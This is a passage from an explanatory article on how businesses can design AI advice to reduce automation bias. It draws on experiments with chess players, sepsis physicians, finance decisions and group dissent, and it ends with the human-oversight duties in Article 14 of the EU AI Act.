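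One reason may be that the AI's second opinion was not independent. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that when the AI answered after the clinician, it often repeated the clinician's diagnoses, despite instructions to reason independently. Managers who want an independent second opinion should keep their own lists of options out of the prompt.

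### Flagging a decision without recommending an answer

An AI can also point out that a decision matters and leave the answer to the person. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, INSEAD Knowledge) describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 titled masters. In some games, an "action signal" showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, an "attention signal" indicated only that the moment was critical. They also played some games without AI.

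Both signals led to better results than no AI. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but players made more mistakes on the following moves and took longer over them. Attention signals made players slow down, and their later moves improved too. For expert players, attention signals provided over 70% of the benefit of action signals. Less experienced players gained less from them and often needed to see the move.

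Poulidis and colleagues think seeing the answer interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. One player admitted to becoming lazy and no longer calculating. The recommended moves may also have led to positions the players did not know how to handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a strong program's best move assumes equally strong moves afterwards. Suppose one move wins 80% of the time with perfect follow-up but only 50% of the time for this player, while a simpler move wins 70% of the time with perfect follow-up and 60% for this player. The program would recommend the first, although the player would do better with the second. A chatbot can make the same mistake by recommending a launch that only an experienced exporter could carry out.

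Attention signals take time, so they suit decisions that allow it. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot about to collide with another aircraft, who needs an instruction instead. The signals also depend on the AI identifying critical moments, which a chess program can do very accurately. A chatbot may flag the Polish tariff but not a more serious problem with after-sales service, which managers could then miss.

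### One recommendation, several options or a warning

Asking the chatbot for several options instead of one may help keep alternatives open. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 228 US critical-care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure.

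Each physician chose treatments for four to six complex cases based on real patients. A specialised AI used the records of similar patients to estimate the risk of death under each treatment. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see the treatment with the lowest estimated risk, two or three low-risk options to consider, or one to three high-risk options to avoid. Everyone also had one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice beforehand.

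| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. None of the three groups given advice differed significantly from physicians without it, although the single-recommendation group came close.

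The single recommendation was often poor, but physicians adapted it. When the advice was bad, 39% of their choices were one step away from the recommended treatment (for example, the same amount of fluid but a different use of drugs), compared with 26% without AI. When the advice was good, the share fell from 49% without AI to 21% with it. The physicians seem to have treated the recommendation as a starting point and changed it mostly when it needed changing.

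Physicians who saw treatments to consider were less selective. They chose a listed treatment 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without AI, and did not do so significantly more often when the list was good than when it was poor. Warnings could also mislead physicians. When the advice was poor, those told to avoid certain treatments chose them 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI, even though some were good choices.

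Some physicians disliked conflicting options. Six of the 158 who left comments described confusion or discomfort when the AI suggested very different treatments, and five of those six were in the group with options to consider. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Another 23 said they would rather see what to do than what not to do. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that interpreting the options took effort that physicians could have given to the patient.

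A single recommendation may not always be best. The AI did better than the original doctors across 6,928 past patients, but the researchers chose cases of a kind on which it did worse. The physicians were also specialists, and they could adjust a treatment by degrees. A manager choosing between Poland and Turkey can't do that, although the same approach could work for a launch budget.

The right number of options also depends on how much the AI knows about what the person wants. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026) analyse this in a theoretical model of shopping in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*. If the founder leaves three criteria unstated and each has three possible levels, the chatbot needs 27 recommendations (3³) to cover every combination. Stating the criteria may take less effort than reading all 27 recommendations.

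A system can also rule out options and let the person choose among the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2026) builds on classification experiments in which experts using systems that controlled how much choice they had outperformed both unaided experts and the AI alone. Fewer options can therefore lead to better decisions, but only if the system seldom removes the best one.

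### Leaving some decisions without advice

When an AI withholds advice because it is likely to be wrong, the person has to decide alone. Suppose an AI is right on 78 of the 80 questions it is confident about and on 12 of the 20 it is unsure about, for a total of 90. If it advises only on the 80 and a manager follows that advice, the manager ends with 92 right answers after getting 14 of the other 20 right, but only 88 after getting 10 right.

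*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines how people react to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. After answering, they saw any available advice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written beforehand, and could change their answer. One group received advice every time. The other was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's answer.

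| Self-rated financial skill | Always received advice | Sometimes received none |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The gaps in advice mainly stopped confident people from becoming less willing to accept it. On questions they had first answered wrongly, their acceptance fell from 57% to 41% when the AI always advised, but went from 61% to 67% when it sometimes didn't. Chance could explain the drop among everyone else. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect on confident people to the lower effort of dealing with less advice. But in their statistical model, lower effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, so it explains little of the 15-point difference.

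Because the AI's advice was always sound and the researchers withheld it at random, the experiment doesn't show whether withholding doubtful advice prevents errors. It also suggests a risk that people who become more willing to accept advice will accept more wrong advice.

### Adapting the help to the person

Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes a system that decides how much help to give each person on each question. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave it four choices: no help, help on request, an explanation without an answer, or a recommendation with an explanation. It learned from the records of 142 people who had received these kinds of help at random, using the rule

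Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, including how certain the AI is and how much the person enjoys effortful thinking. The symbol a is the kind of help, and r is the reward, such as 1 for a right answer. Q is the system's estimate of how well that help works in that situation, and α sets how far each new result changes the estimate. The γ term adds the value of later situations, s′.

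To maximise immediate accuracy, the researchers set γ, the weight given to later results, to 0. Q then estimates how often people in a given situation were right with each kind of help. If they were right 80% of the time without help and 60% with a recommendation, the system gives no help. To teach people the task, the researchers set γ to 0.99, because learning shows only in answers to later questions.

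Two experiments tested the system with 316 and 964 people, who chose exercises for fictitious characters. In both, people were more accurate with the version that maximised accuracy than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, those who enjoyed effortful thinking got 75% of answers right with this version, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI.

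Teaching people proved harder. The version meant to teach led to more learning than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people who enjoyed effortful thinking less. Even in that group, the researchers did not detect more learning than when the recommendation was always shown.

The accuracy version tended to give no help when the AI was wrong and a recommendation when it was right. A real system can do this only if it has some sign of when it is likely to be wrong, and a chatbot's stated confidence may not provide one. The system also needs a record of many similar decisions with known answers. A bank has such records for loans, but the water-filter company has none for entering foreign markets.

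### Making people pause

Researchers have long tried to reduce over-reliance through cognitive forcing, which uses designs that make people stop and think, such as letting them choose whether to see a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues note that such designs reduced over-reliance in earlier work, but that people who enjoyed effortful thinking benefited more. The extra effort also tended to make the task less enjoyable. In their own data, those who got less enjoyment from effortful thinking seldom asked for the AI's help when they had to request it, so they may also miss good advice.

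A pause can also include guidance on what to think about. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which AI explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate.

A good test of whether pausing improves decisions about AI advice needs both sound and flawed advice, because otherwise someone who rejects everything will look careful. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students received eight AI suggestions for improving their own proposals, four sound and four flawed. One group of 65 had to accept or reject each suggestion, and another group of 65 also had to write a brief reason each time. A third group could accept everything at once. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of giving reasons from the effect of considering each suggestion individually.

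The design also requires users to give reasons for accepting a suggestion, not just for rejecting it. If the founder had to write two sentences on why Poland is the right choice, accepting the recommendation would no longer be easier than rejecting it.

Whether a pause is worth the time depends on how often the company makes the decision. A 20-second pause on each of 1,000 loan applications adds up to more than five and a half hours. When a company is making a single decision about which country to launch in, even a day's delay is minor compared with a failed launch.

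### Supporting dissent when ranks differ

These measures help people judge advice by themselves, but the sales manager already doubts Poland and needs a way to say so in front of her boss. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested two ways AI might help. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions led seniors to favour a safe option and juniors a bolder one, and juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

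Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o added a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also privately send it objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this feature. Afterwards, the juniors rated the discussions from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relayed objections |
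|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

With only the AI's counterarguments, juniors felt less marginalised and were more satisfied. One said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. But the juniors did not feel significantly safer about disagreeing or significantly more influential.

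Juniors felt less safe and more marginalised when the AI relayed their objections, probably because they saw the group ignore their ideas. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for the AI's turn to speak, and some disliked how it reworded their views. They wrote somewhat longer messages in these discussions, but the increase was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

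Neither version clearly changed what the groups decided. About 80% of all final decisions matched the seniors' preference. The tasks had no right answers, so the study cannot show whether decisions improved. Only 12 juniors tried each version, so the results about their feelings are uncertain too. Still, a company could easily mistake happier juniors for a sign of better decisions when the seniors are choosing what they would have chosen anyway.

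### Feedback, records and responsibility

Feedback has the most direct evidence of the measures that apply to the whole organisation rather than a single decision. In Shaw and Nave's third study, pay and immediate feedback together roughly doubled the share of wrong advice that people overrode. The results of entering a market take years to appear, but managers could ask the chatbot for forecasts that they can check within weeks, such as a freight quote or the number of distributors who reply. This suggestion is untested, and a chatbot that is good at forecasting freight prices may still be bad at choosing countries.

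The evidence for override logs is indirect. The bail study needed records of the recommendations, the judges' decisions and what released defendants went on to do to identify which judges' overrides helped. But this doesn't show that keeping a log by itself improves decisions. A useful log would record each manager's first view, the AI's recommendation, the final choice and the result. If a company records only overrides, it will find the managers' mistakes but miss the AI mistakes they accepted.

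A company could find some mistakes by checking a random sample of the AI recommendations it accepted. If one in 20 is wrong, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

The combined forecasts of Aitchison and colleagues give some support for using different sources, but the benefit depends on which sources are used. Changing the prompt adds only some variety, and a dissenting AI did not clearly improve the judgment of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants. The customer records and the sales manager's contacts are likely to add more than another chatbot would.

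The support for making a named person responsible for the opposing case is mostly advice. Lee and colleagues note that appointed devil's advocates often don't believe what they argue, may be shunned for challenging powerful colleagues and cannot raise objections that others keep to themselves. The company could avoid the first problem by choosing someone who really disagrees. It could also give the sales manager two days before the meeting to prepare a case for Turkey as complete as the chatbot's case for Poland.

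An official role might also reduce the blame she risks. In the earlier example, blame for a failure mattered three times as much to her as credit for a success, so she stayed silent even though she gave Turkey a 65% chance. If the role made blame and credit matter equally, she would speak up whenever she put the chance above 50%.

### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require companies to take automation bias into account for high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess individuals' creditworthiness. A chatbot that advises a company on where to sell water filters would not normally count as high-risk.

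Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them for effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives people information or recommendations for decisions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

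An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A common objection is that requiring people to oversee an AI does not make them able to. Buçinca told Harvard SEAS that many policy frameworks, including the AI Act, assume that adding a human decision-maker will reduce errors. The US bail judges had full authority to override the algorithm, and 90% of them did worse than the algorithm. Awareness may not help much either, since participants in Pearson and colleagues' experiment were poor at judging how much they had relied on the advice.

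Even a trained reviewer can increase the total number of errors. If a bank's AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 credit decisions, a reviewer who corrects 30% of them but overturns 2% of the right decisions fixes 15 errors and adds 19.

The objection applies less to a provider that takes the design duty seriously, because the law allows the measures that worked in experiments. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. To test whether its reviewers can do the job, a bank could mix applications with known answers, including some with wrong recommendations, into their ordinary work, as the experimenters did.
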